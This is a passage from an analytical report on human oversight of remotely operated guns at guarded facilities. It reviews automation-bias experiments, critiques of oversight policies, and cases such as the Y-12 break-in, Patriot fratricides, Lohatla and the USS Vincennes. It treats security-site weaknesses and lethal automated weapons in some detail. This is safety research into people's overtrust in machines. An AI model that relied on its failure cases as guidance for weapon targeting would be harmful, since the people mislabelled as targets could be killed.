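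Kahn and colleagues think the cadets' military and AI training may explain the gap, though they say the experiment can't prove it. The cadets may instead simply have been better at the task. They got 77% of the practice rounds right, while the public got 52%, barely better than guessing between two answers. Somebody who is guessing has little reason to resist advice. The researchers adjusted for practice scores and still found a gap, but five practice rounds are a rough measure of skill. The public also took the survey three years before the cadets did, when fewer people had used AI.

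Both groups in the same experiment probably rejected good advice less often than the apparent rate of about 45%. Five easy rounds per cadet, with AI advice in four-ninths of them, should give about 524 trials, close to the 516 the researchers counted. The total therefore seems to include trials in which the AI agreed with the cadet's first answer, so a cadet who was already right and kept his answer would count as having rejected the advice.

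The earlier survey, reported in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023), covered 9,000 adults in nine countries. People with a little knowledge of AI were the easiest to sway. After AI advice, the estimated chance of changing an answer was 20% for people with the least background in AI, 25% for those in the middle and 16% for those with the most. People who got every practice round right were harder to sway, changing their answers 18% of the time after AI advice, compared with more than 25% for people who got none right. The advice was right or wrong at random, so these figures measure how easily people were swayed, not how often they were misled.

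### Bad advice that the operator can't check

People did much worse when they had to rely on memory. Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, showed participants eight aerial pictures for 0.65 seconds each, half marked as enemies and half as civilians. One picture then reappeared without its mark. Participants said whether it had been marked as an enemy or a civilian, heard a robot's opinion, answered again and decided whether to fire a simulated missile. A reminder that mistakes could kill children encouraged them to take the task seriously.

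Researchers ran an experiment with 135 people in a laboratory and 423 online. A robot introduced itself as fallible, and it agreed or disagreed at random.

| | Laboratory | Online |
|---|---|---|
| First answers that were right | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Identifications reversed when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Final answers that were right when the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |
| Decisions about firing reversed when the robot disagreed | 61.9% | 66.7% |

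The robot's appearance made little difference. In the online experiment, people reversed their identifications 67.9% of the time with an expressive humanoid and 65.1% of the time with a plain machine that displayed text. A site can't expect operators to be sceptical of software just because it appears as a box on a screen.

These people could reasonably change their minds, since they didn't know that the robot was guessing and were unsure of their own answers. Somebody who is right 72% of the time and believes the robot is right 85% of the time should side with the robot when they disagree. If their errors are independent, the robot would be right in about 69% of those disagreements. The experiment is better evidence that people readily assume an untested machine is competent than that they reason badly from that assumption.

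A robot's agreement may be as dangerous as its disagreement when the person it advises is operating a gun. When the robot agreed, participants who kept their answers became about 16 percentage points more confident, even though its agreement carried no information. An operator who half suspects that a pipe is a rifle could likewise become sure because the software labels it a rifle.

The gap between the cadets and Holbrook's participants arises partly because Holbrook's figures count only cases where the robot disagreed with the participant. The tasks and the people also differed. For an operator, the most obvious difference is that the cadets could check by looking at the aircraft again. A gun's video feed should therefore be clear enough for the operator to judge the person himself, and he should keep it in view when the software shows its assessment.

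### Missing alerts

In the cases so far, the machine gave wrong advice. It can also fail to give any, as alarm-filtering software would if it closed a real alert. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes an experiment that covered both failures. It appears to be the one that Skitka, Mosier and Burdick published in 1999. Eighty students flew a simulated aircraft for a little over an hour. They kept a symbol on a moving target with a joystick, watched gauges and pressed buttons at points on a map. If a gauge went into the red, they had 10 seconds to respond.

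Half of the participants had a computerised aid that told them when to act. The researchers warned them that the aid could be wrong but that the gauges and map were always right. Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction in six others.

| | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Correct responses to the 88 events that the aid handled properly | 83.0 | 71.9 |
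| Events missed out of the six that the aid failed to announce | 2.4 | 0.2 |
| Wrong instructions followed, out of six | 3.9 | Not applicable |

The aid made people better overall and much worse when it failed. Without it, students caught 97% of the six events, and with it they caught 59%. (Skitka's discussion gives 65%, but the other totals in the report fit the lower figure.)

Suppose a site's software misses 5% of intruders. An operator who caught 97% of the intruders it missed would leave 0.15% of all intruders undetected, while one who caught only 59% would leave about 2%, or some 14 times as many. The operator watches less carefully because the software is there, so a designer would be wrong to count the two as independent safeguards.

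The students underestimated the aid, believing on average that it was about 82% reliable when it was 94% reliable. Those who felt it relieved them of responsibility made more errors of both kinds. Correcting operators' estimates of a machine's accuracy may therefore not be enough if they still think watching is the machine's job.

Switching the software off may not restore an operator's unaided judgement. *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* describes experiments in which people who had worked with a biased AI kept making its errors after the researchers took it away. An operator who takes over by hand during a software fault could also keep repeating the software's errors.

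### What reduces the errors

In a second experiment, Skitka tested four remedies with 144 students, who worked alone or in pairs. She told some only that they could check the aid's instructions, told others that they must, and taught others about the errors people typically make with such aids and how to avoid them. Half the students also saw the word "Verify" beside every instruction.

| Training | Wrong instructions followed, out of six |
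|---|---|
| You can check the aid | 3.84 |
| You must check the aid | 3.31 |
| Typical errors explained, and you must check the aid | 2.59 |

A few minutes of teaching students about typical errors reduced the number of wrong instructions they followed by about a third, a substantial effect (roughly three-quarters of a standard deviation), although they still followed 43% of them. The training did not reduce the number of events they missed. Just telling people to check made no reliable difference, and the word "Verify" had no effect, so a site shouldn't expect much from a warning label on the console.

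A second person didn't help either. The second student in each pair had multiplication problems to do while watching the screen, which may have been a distraction, but people in real control rooms also have other work. Each person in a pair may also rely on the other. Skitka cites an earlier experiment in which groups of three watching for brief flashes on a screen made more than twice as many errors as people working alone. The two-person rule for the guns at Y-12 may still prevent a slip or deliberate misuse by one operator. To catch mistaken identifications as well, the second person would probably have to judge the target before hearing the first person's opinion.

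Telling people how reliable a machine is has worked better in a task closer to a gun operator's. Soldiers can use combat-identification aids, which send a signal to a target and detect any reply from a friendly transponder. A reply shows that the target is friendly, but no reply could mean an enemy, a civilian or a comrade with a broken transponder. *Trust and Reliance on an Automated Combat Identification System* (Wang, Jamieson and Hollands, 2009) tested 24 people on a simulated version of the task, using aids of varying reliability. The half who knew how reliable the aid was adjusted their readiness to shoot more appropriately. The experiment was small, and knowing the machine's reliability might help less if an operator has stopped looking.

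A review cited by Kahn and colleagues found that the most effective designs make people think critically about the machine's output and check it independently. Complicated explanations can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI.

One way to force people to think is to delay the machine's advice or show it only when they ask. Holbrook and colleagues cite an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues in which such designs reduced overtrust, though the task was planning healthy meals. Holbrook's participants answered first and still reversed most of their answers when the robot disagreed, so making people answer first isn't enough by itself. A delay also uses up some of the few seconds a gun operator may have.

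Another option is to give the operator less to do. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh had people monitor an automated system in a flight simulator (*Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"*, 1993). When they also had other tasks, they detected far fewer of the system's failures if its reliability was constant than if it varied. When they only had to monitor, they detected failures very well in both cases. The experiment varied the number of tasks, not machines, but it is a reason for caution about the "One Operator, Multiple Weapons" idea. A guard who also handles gate passes and radio calls may miss the few mistakes his software makes.

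### Would trained guards do better?

Most of these participants had no stake in the outcome and no experience of the job. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) sorted experiments on automation bias by who took part. Nine found the bias and four didn't. Five of the nine used online workers, who had no stake in the task and earn more by finishing quickly. When experts did tasks similar to their own work, the bias was much weaker or absent. This is encouraging for a site with well-trained operators, though the experts in such studies rarely have to decide within seconds.

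Professional training doesn't remove the problem. Mosier, Skitka and Heers tested pilots who flew aircraft with computerised cockpits, and found that making them accountable for their performance did not improve it. Pilots who already felt accountable checked the automation more often and made fewer errors, but they may have been more careful people anyway. These results make it doubtful that the threat of prosecution would improve an operator's decisions.

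The pilots also tended to "remember" seeing expected cues that had not been there. An operator who shot a maintenance worker might sincerely testify that the software's warning had matched what he saw on the screen, even if it hadn't. A recording of the screen would be much better evidence than his memory.

Operators might be more careful when the stakes are real. Holbrook and colleagues found that even in a simulation, people were less willing to change their answer from civilian to enemy than from enemy to civilian. Soldiers may also resist some kinds of advice more than others. *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of ethical decisions in the military, reports that several participants said a machine couldn't understand morality, and none reported following one blindly. But people who doubt a machine's moral judgement may still trust it to identify a target, and they don't always know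 what has influenced them.

The experiments differ most from a control room in how often the machine was wrong. The aid in Skitka's first experiment failed 12 times in about an hour, and roughly half of the advice in the aircraft and drone experiments was wrong. The classifier in the earlier calculation mislabels ten harmless things a year, so an operator might go months without seeing it make a mistake. A review by Lyell and Coiera, cited by Kahn and colleagues, found that people make more automation-bias errors with aids that are constantly accurate than with aids whose accuracy varies. The frequent errors in the experiments therefore probably make operators look more alert than they would be at work, although the use of inexperienced participants may make them look more gullible.

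### Does human oversight give false assurance?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green, an American researcher on technology and public policy, examined 41 such policies and concluded that people are mostly unable to do what the policies ask of them. He argues that requiring human oversight can make matters worse, because it gives officials a reason to adopt faulty software they would otherwise reject and shifts blame from those who chose the software to the person supervising it. Green would make an agency show that the software is suitable and that its form of oversight works in practice, then submit both to public review before adopting them.

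He was writing about government decisions in general, but the argument also applies to guns. If the operator approves nearly everything the software labels hostile, a rule that only a human command may fire the weapon protects few of the people the software mislabels. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, similarly warn that over-reliance erodes a user's ability to meaningfully control an AI system.

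The main counterargument is that people do catch machines' errors when they have information the machine lacks. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) studied workers who screened calls about child abuse in Pennsylvania. A technical fault had given some families the wrong risk scores. The workers were less likely to follow the software's recommendation when the score was wrong, even though nobody had told them about the fault. Because they were experienced and doing their real jobs, this is stronger evidence than another experiment with students. But they could also draw on the call and official records, and they had far longer than a few seconds to decide, whereas a gun operator often has only the picture that the software has misread.

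Green's critics can also point out that poor oversight is better than none. Skitka's students refused 35% of the aid's wrong instructions, all of which a machine acting alone would have carried out. If a supervisor stopped the same share of wrong shots, a gun that would otherwise fire at ten harmless targets a year would fire at six or seven, which is an improvement but still more than any site could defend.

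Whether the operator makes a site safer therefore depends on what security the site would have without him. Even an inattentive operator saves some lives if the gun would otherwise fire by itself. But if the site would otherwise rely on barriers and guards, managers may install a gun they would never have accepted without an operator, and it could kill people who would have been safe.

A site with a remote gun could supply much of the evidence Green demands by adding wrong software labels to the staged encounters with actors suggested earlier, without telling the operators which labels are wrong. The wrong labels would have to be rare and spread over ordinary shifts, because operators who expect a trick every few minutes will check more carefully than usual.

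## What accidents and break-ins show

Guards and soldiers in real accidents and break-ins had to make decisions with lives at stake, unlike participants in experiments. A good inquiry can establish what the machines displayed, how people interpreted it and how long they had to decide. Few published cases involve guarded facilities, and none appears to include a death caused by a remote gun. The closest cases, in which automated weapons killed the wrong people, are military.

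### The break-in at Y-12

Before dawn on 28 July 2012, three peace activists cut through the fences around the building at Y-12 that stores highly enriched uranium. They were Megan Rice, an 82-year-old nun; Michael Walli, 63; and Greg Boertje-Obed, 57. They spray-painted slogans on the building, splashed blood on it and hit it with hammers.

The best account of that night is the Department of Energy Office of Inspector General's *Inquiry into the Security Breach at the National Nuclear Security Administration's Y-12* (2012). Much of the equipment worked, as the following table shows.

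| What happened | What the guards did |
|---|---|
| Several alarms went off at the building | They knew at once, but nobody promptly sent an officer to look |
| A movable camera showed the intruders at the fences | The officer operating it did not notice them |
| A local alarm sounded | Another officer silenced it without looking outside |
| The intruders hammered on the wall | Officers assumed they were maintenance workers |
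| A patrol officer drove up | He noticed the intruders only when they approached his vehicle and surrendered |

A fixed camera covering the area had been out of service for about six months. Another security feature was also not working, and the inspector general thought that, if working, it would probably have revealed the intruders as soon as they entered the security zone.

The guards took more than two hours to apprehend the group, according to the Arms Control Association's *Security Breached at HEU Facility*. The International Panel on Fissile Materials' *Unprecedented security breach at the key U.S. HEU storage facility* (2012) reports that accounts conflict on how much of that time the activists spent inside the perimeter. Either way, the guards failed because they didn't realise anything was wrong, so a faster way to communicate with a gun would not have helped them.

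### Were people the weak link?

The case for blaming people is strong. Sensors detected the intruders and a camera filmed them, but officers dismissed or overlooked the alarms and the footage. An assessment two months earlier had found that the alarm system was highly likely to detect intruders. That may well have been true of the sensors, but the assessment didn't test whether anyone would act on the alarms.

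However, the guards had learned to discount alarms because so few signalled a real threat. Michael Turner, the subcommittee's chairman, described "sky-high" rates of false and nuisance alarms at a hearing published as the House Armed Services Committee's *Y-12 Intrusion* (2013). According to Huotari's *Y-12 security breach ‘obvious dereliction of duty’* (2012), animals had set off many of the alarms, which might have "numbed" the guards. At the site in the earlier calculation, with 100,000 harmless detections for every intrusion, a guard who dismissed every alarm without looking would be right 99.999% of the time and would probably come to trust his judgement.

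Managers also let the equipment decay. Contractor and federal officials received a daily list of degraded equipment, but nobody assessed the faults' combined effect. Some federal officials believed they could not order repairs while the contractor had compensatory measures in place, such as sending an officer to look. Yet the repairs were easy. One camera only needed switching on, and technicians fixed another within 24 hours, according to the American Institute of Physics.

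New technology made some of these problems worse. Y-12 was installing $85 million of security improvements without adding maintenance staff, so the people who should have been repairing old equipment were busy installing new equipment. NNSA headquarters had also told its sites to plan for smaller security budgets, partly because of "new and enhanced technology". The guard contractor responded by ending nightly patrols inside the site and reducing its roving patrols. A site that buys robots to save on guards could easily repeat this mistake, because the savings start at once but the robots still need maintenance.

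People were therefore a weak link at Y-12, but replacing them would not have fixed the faulty equipment. Software that closed routine alerts might have closed these too, since most earlier alarms at the same fences had been harmless. Video software that looked for people would have had a better chance, because current vision models can fairly easily spot three people cutting a fence, and the intruders were visible on the officer's screen. The break-in is good evidence for giving guards this kind of help, provided the cameras work.

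### Would an automatic gun have shot the protesters?

The three activists crossed several "lethal force" zones, according to a federal appeals court's opinion in *United States v. Walli* (FindLaw). (The court counted four layers of fences, while the inspector general counted three around the building.) An automatic gun programmed to treat everyone in those zones as hostile would probably have killed all three.

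A classifier trained to separate intruders from employees would have been right to label the three people intruders. They carried tools and were damaging a building full of bomb material at night. But the Energy Department's own rule allows deadly force only in extreme necessity, and it wasn't necessary against people who surrendered to the first guard they met. A more accurate classifier wouldn't solve this problem if it still only identified intruders and didn't assess whether deadly force was necessary.

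A gun that gave a spoken warning and recognised surrender might have spared the activists, but they had accepted that they might die and might have ignored the warning. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Security at Y-12 nun too good* (2012), Rice and her companions cut the first fence even though they assumed it was probably electrified.

The danger to employees may have been greater. Security officers told the inspector general that maintenance workers often appeared outside the building at night without warning. NNSA questioned this, and the inspector general couldn't fully reconcile the accounts. The office that ran each shift confirmed that roofers, utility repairers and fire personnel worked early in the morning, but said there was a process for approving and communicating such work. If the officers were right, an automatic gun would have encountered legitimate workers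 on the same ground, at similar hours, long before any protesters arrived.

Y-12 also had remotely operated guns, but Sandia National Laboratories doesn't specify which buildings they covered, and the inspector general's public findings don't mention them. A gun that needed an operator's command would almost certainly not have fired that night, because nobody had identified a target. That would have been a good outcome for the wrong reason, because the gun would also not have fired if the three intruders had carried explosives.

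### The guard who kept his gun holstered

Kirk Garland, the first officer to reach the activists, had guarded nuclear weapons sites for 30 years. He told Oak Ridge Today that he was alone with them for three to five minutes and did not draw his weapon because they were unarmed and elderly and obeyed his spoken orders. He said he would have acted differently if they had pulled a knife.

The inspector general criticised almost everything else about his response. He briefly stayed in his vehicle to answer a supervisor's call. He let the activists move about and take things out of their backpacks, left his own weapon exposed, and looked away from them when he should have been covering his supervisor. Rice disputed the last point, saying she never saw him take his eyes off the group.

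Both judgements can be right. Garland had no good reason to shoot, and his restraint is the clearest published example of a guard at a nuclear site correctly deciding that lethal force against intruders was unnecessary. But he judged them harmless mostly by how they looked and behaved, and he couldn't have known that their backpacks held no explosives. A remote operator would have had even less evidence, since talking to them would have required a loudspeaker and microphone.

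Garland's employer fired him. The termination notice cited "blatant disregard for the situation", according to the Exchange Monitor's *Nuclear Security & Deterrence Monitor Vol. 22 No. 09*. Daniel Poneman, the deputy energy secretary, told Congress that six senior contractor managers had retired or lost their posts at Y-12 and contractors had fired, demoted or suspended five guards. Turner objected that, as far as he could tell, only Garland had been fired.

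Garland's faults went beyond his choice not to draw a gun, but a colleague could reasonably conclude from his case that using too little force is worse for a guard's career than using too much. An operator who expects to lose his job for hesitating is more likely to press the fire button before he is sure.

### A patrol robot and a small child

In July 2016, a Knightscope K5 patrol robot collided with a 16-month-old boy at the Stanford Shopping Center in California. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 51* dates the collision to 7 July, and The Stanford Daily's *Knightscope issues report on robot incident at Stanford Mall* (2016) dates it to 8 July.

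According to The Robot Report, the boy's mother said the robot hit his head, knocked him face down and kept moving. It then ran over his right foot, which swelled but did not break, according to Fortune (2016). She also said a security guard had told her that the same robot had hurt another child days earlier.

Knightscope gave reporters a quite different account, based on the robot's own video. The company said that the boy ran towards the robot, which veered away and stopped, and that he then looked back at his parents, ran into it and fell (KTVU, *Shopping center docks security robots after child injured in accident*).

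The important disagreement is whether the robot stopped after touching the child. If it did, its safety function worked, and the remaining hazard was a heavy object standing where toddlers play. If it kept moving, the function failed. The mother saw the incident, but it was frightening and lasted only seconds. The company had the recording, but it also had a strong commercial interest in how people understood the incident. No official inquiry appears to have settled the matter. An independent investigator could have compared the video with the robot's motor records.

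Nobody at a remote console could realistically have prevented the collision, because the encounter was too short and a guard would have had to be watching that robot at that moment. The shopping centre later took its robots off patrol, which was a slower form of override. This protected other children, but it happened only because someone had complained about the injury.

### Accidental shots at Energy Department sites

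The Energy Department does not appear to have published any report of a malfunction in its Remotely Operated Weapon System (ROWS). Its records of accidental shots concern ordinary guns. *Unintentional Discharge of Firearms* (2018) counted 15 unintended shots at department sites since 2007, seven of them since 2012. In one of its examples, all of which come from training, an officer on a firing range raised his hand for help with his rifle. When the instructor asked what was wrong, the officer put his finger on the trigger and accidentally fired.

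The department traced most of the problem to people. Of 11 incidents it analysed by cause, five involved a finger on the trigger too early, and six involved someone who did not know the gun was loaded. A remote gun could prevent some of these, because nobody has to holster it and a good display shows whether it is ready to fire. But technicians still have to load, clean and repair it, and the department says some of the other accidental shots happened during cleaning.

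The older records suggest such accidents can cluster. In February 2007, an officer at the Nevada Test Site shot a bullet-resistant window while he and a colleague were practising fast draws without permission. It was the site's third unintended shot within a year, according to the *Summary Report of Occurrences Reviewed From February 12* (2007).

The department's summary may also be incomplete. It says careful handling of the muzzle prevented injuries "in all incidents". But in July 2013, a weapon fired inside an armoured vehicle at Y-12 as an officer was moving it, and two officers received minor injuries, according to Oak Ridge Today. That incident may not have been among the 11, or whoever wrote the summary may have overlooked it. Either explanation is a reason not to treat a short official list as a full count.

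The absence of remote guns from these lists is only mildly reassuring. A site may keep a malfunction report classified, and if a gun swings the wrong way without firing, no one may report it at all. Even if 50 guns had run for 18 years without an inadvertent shot, the true rate of such shots could still be as high as one in 300 gun-years, at 95% confidence. That is more than 3,000 times the one-in-a-million figure in the standard.

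### Patriot batteries in Iraq, 2003

The American Patriot system uses radar to find aircraft and missiles, uses software to classify them, and fires interceptors at them. Its crews can approve each engagement or let the system fire automatically. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down two allied aircraft, killing all three people on board.

On the night of 22 March, a British Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait. A Patriot battery's software classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, and displayed it as heading straight for the battery's crew. They interrogated it electronically and received no reply identifying it as friendly. The Ministry of Defence's inquiry concluded that the aircraft's identification equipment had probably lost power. The battery's crew had about a minute to decide, and they fired, killing Flight Lieutenants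 Kevin Main and David Williams.

A person made this decision and could have withheld fire. The inquiry found that if the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But the crew thought a missile was heading for them, and their training had focused on recognising threats rather than false alarms. The software's criteria for identifying missiles were also too broad, because they covered missiles from around the world that Iraq was not known to have.

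Eleven days later, on 2 April, a Patriot battery shot down an American F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official, recounts in *Army of None* (2018) that commanders had responded to the Tornado's loss by keeping launchers on standby. When an apparent ballistic missile showed up on the screen, a headquarters ordered the battery to make its launchers ready. Because the battery was in automatic mode, this was enough to make them fire. There was no ballistic missile, and the interceptors hit White's aircraft.

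The standby rule was a sensible override, but the crew removed it with an order that sounded like a step before the decision to fire. An operator who has to give a separate command to fire, as the ROWS standard requires, is better protected against this error, though such an operator could still have fired at the false target a few seconds later.

The Patriots' main job was to defend against ballistic missiles, and a Defense Science Board task force reported in 2005 that they engaged all nine Iraqi missiles that threatened the areas they defended. It also counted about 41,000 coalition aircraft sorties, more than 4,000 for every missile. With that many friendly flights and some 60 batteries tracking them, even a very rare error was likely to happen eventually. On these figures, two of the 11 real targets the Patriots engaged were friendly aircraft. The task force recommended giving operators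 more involvement and control, along with better identification equipment and training.

### An anti-aircraft gun at Lohatla, 2007

On 12 October 2007, a twin-barrelled Oerlikon anti-aircraft gun killed nine South African soldiers and wounded 14 during an exercise at Lohatla. Crews were firing a row of these guns when one jammed, then swung to the side and fired along the row.

Early press reports described a computer-controlled gun that fired shells in every direction while an officer died trying to shut it down. Later accounts describe a single burst of perhaps 15 to 20 shells. The defence minister, Mosiuoa Lekota, announced in January 2008 that the military's board of inquiry had found a mechanical failure, which newspapers attributed to a broken pin. According to some accounts, the gun was also under manual control at the time. The accident is therefore weak evidence about software that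 selects targets, although writers on autonomous weapons often cite it.

The accident is much better evidence about emergency stops. The gun's two barrels each fire about 550 shells a minute, or about 18 a second together, so even someone with a hand on the stop button would hardly have had time to press it. A mechanical stop that kept the barrels from turning towards the other guns might have saved all nine soldiers, if it was strong enough and did not depend on the part that failed.

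### USS Vincennes, 1988

People can also make mistakes when a machine gives them correct information. On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that military aircraft also used. The crew mistook the Airbus for an F-14 fighter. Captain Will Rogers ordered two missiles fired, which killed all 290 people on board.

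Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the Navy's investigation, which could compare what the crew reported with data recorded by the ship's Aegis combat system.

| | What the crew believed | What Aegis recorded |
|---|---|---|
| Height | Descending towards the ship | Climbing steadily |
| Identification signal | A code they associated with F-14s | A civil code |

Rogers decided to fire about three minutes and 40 seconds after learning of a possible threat, much longer than a guard would have in a corridor. The ship sent several radio warnings, but the airliner could not hear those on the military frequency and did not answer the others. An officer called out that it might be a commercial aircraft, and Rogers acknowledged him. But the reports of a diving fighter continued, and they matched the attack everybody expected.

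The investigators suggested that stress and fixation on the task had led crew members to unconsciously distort the data. They noted that the large screens in front of the captain did not display altitude, so he depended on what people told him. If the screens had shown an upward arrow beside the aircraft, somebody might have noticed that it contradicted those reports.

Of these cases, this one best supports automation. Software that only checked whether the aircraft was climbing would have shown that the crew was wrong. That is a reason to have software warn against a shot, but not to have it decide to fire. In an automatic mode, Aegis might still have shot down the airliner, depending on whether the rules its crew had programmed treated an unidentified aircraft heading for the ship as a threat. A guarded site could likewise let software block an operator's shot, for example if the target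 is carrying an employee's radio tag, without letting it start one.

### When somebody held back

Commander David Carlson, captain of the nearby frigate USS Sides, was watching the same airliner. He wrote in the naval journal *Proceedings* in 1989 that he had concluded it was not a threat and was astonished when the Vincennes fired. He was right but did not say so in time, partly because he assumed that the cruiser's better equipment had shown its crew something he had missed. A second observer helps only if he trusts his own reading and has a way to stop the first from firing.

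The best-known case of a person successfully refusing to trust an automated warning comes from the Soviet nuclear early-warning system. On 26 September 1983, its satellites signalled the launch of one American missile and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, correctly reported a false alarm. He thought that a real first strike would involve far more than five missiles, and ground radars had not confirmed any. He had a few minutes to decide and information that the satellites lacked. His job was to report, so nobody knows whether his superiors would have launched anything if he had passed on the warning as real.

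A more ambiguous intervention took place in Iraq two days after the Tornado's loss. The instruments of an American F-16 indicated that a radar had locked onto it, and the pilot fired a missile that hit the radar, which belonged to a Patriot battery. Nobody was hurt. The pilot may have saved himself, but the Patriot crew might never have fired. An electrician working at a guarded facility would have no comparable way to stop a gun aimed at him.

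### The record in 2025 and 2026

There appear to be no published reports from 2025 or 2026 of an armed robot, or a remotely operated gun guarding a facility, injuring someone by mistake. More patrol robots are now in use, but very few are armed, so the lack of shootings is weak evidence of how safe an armed one would be.

The most relevant recent inquiry concerns the cruiser USS Gettysburg, which shot down an American F/A-18 over the Red Sea on 22 December 2024 after mistaking it for an incoming missile. The ship also fired at a second F/A-18 and missed. Both crew members of the first aircraft ejected and survived. The Navy's investigation, released in December 2025, found that the captain had a poor picture of what was happening around his ship and that his crew did not challenge him forcefully enough. That problem had persisted despite 36 years of improvements in computers since the Vincennes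 incident.

### Sorting the failures

| Case | Kind of failure | Time available | Chance to prevent it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Y-12, 2012 | Failure to respond | Many minutes | Guards could have looked outside |
| Energy Department guards' own guns | Inadvertent firing | Almost none | Only before anyone touched the trigger |
| Lohatla, 2007 | Inadvertent firing | About a second for the burst | Only a physical barrier or better maintenance |
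| Tornado, 2003 | Mistaken engagement | About a minute | The crew could have waited |
| F/A-18, 2003 | Mistaken engagement, with a shot the battery's crew did not separately command | Probably seconds | The crew could have left the launchers on standby |
| USS Vincennes, 1988 | Mistaken engagement | 3 minutes 40 seconds | The captain could have held fire |
| USS Gettysburg, 2024 | Mistaken engagement | Short | The captain could have held fire |

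The Knightscope collision doesn't fit any of these groups, because the robot had no weapon and was not responding to an intruder.

In most of the mistaken engagements, a person had a working way to prevent the shot and chose to fire. The earlier calculation of how often a supervisor can stop a shot in time assumed that the supervisor would recognize when to stop it. That assumption can be wrong. The captain of the Vincennes had nearly four minutes, and in that time he became more certain of a false belief. Extra time helps more when it brings new information, such as the change in the Tornado's flight path, than when the operator only hears the same mistake from several people.

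### What inquiries leave out

These cases cannot show how often such failures happen, because that depends on how many similar situations ended without an accident. Unusually, the task force on the Patriot published the number of sorties, but this is only a rough measure, since one flight might pass a dozen batteries and another none. For remote guns, the number of weapons, the hours they are live and the number of people they have aimed at are all secret or unrecorded.

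Successful overrides are even harder to count. Suppose supervisors at one group of sites stop 95 of 100 wrong shots, while those at another group stop five of ten. Each group has five shootings, so investigators would write five reports about each, and nobody could tell from the reports that the first group's supervisors stopped a much larger share.

Some of the evidence is also secret. The inspector general gave NNSA details about the Y-12 break-in that the public version omits. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, an independent federal body that monitors safety at the department's nuclear sites, once suspended many of its routine reports during a review of what was too sensitive to publish, according to the Exchange Monitor's *DNFSB suspends publication of many regular reports on DOE ops*. Some secrecy is necessary, but a site could publish how many times its operators cancelled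 a shot without revealing where its guns are.

In 2018 the Energy Department advised its sites to track every breach of the safety rules for ordinary firearms, including those in which no weapon fired. A similar log for remote guns would record each time an operator armed a weapon and then held fire, each time a second person objected, and who the target turned out to be.
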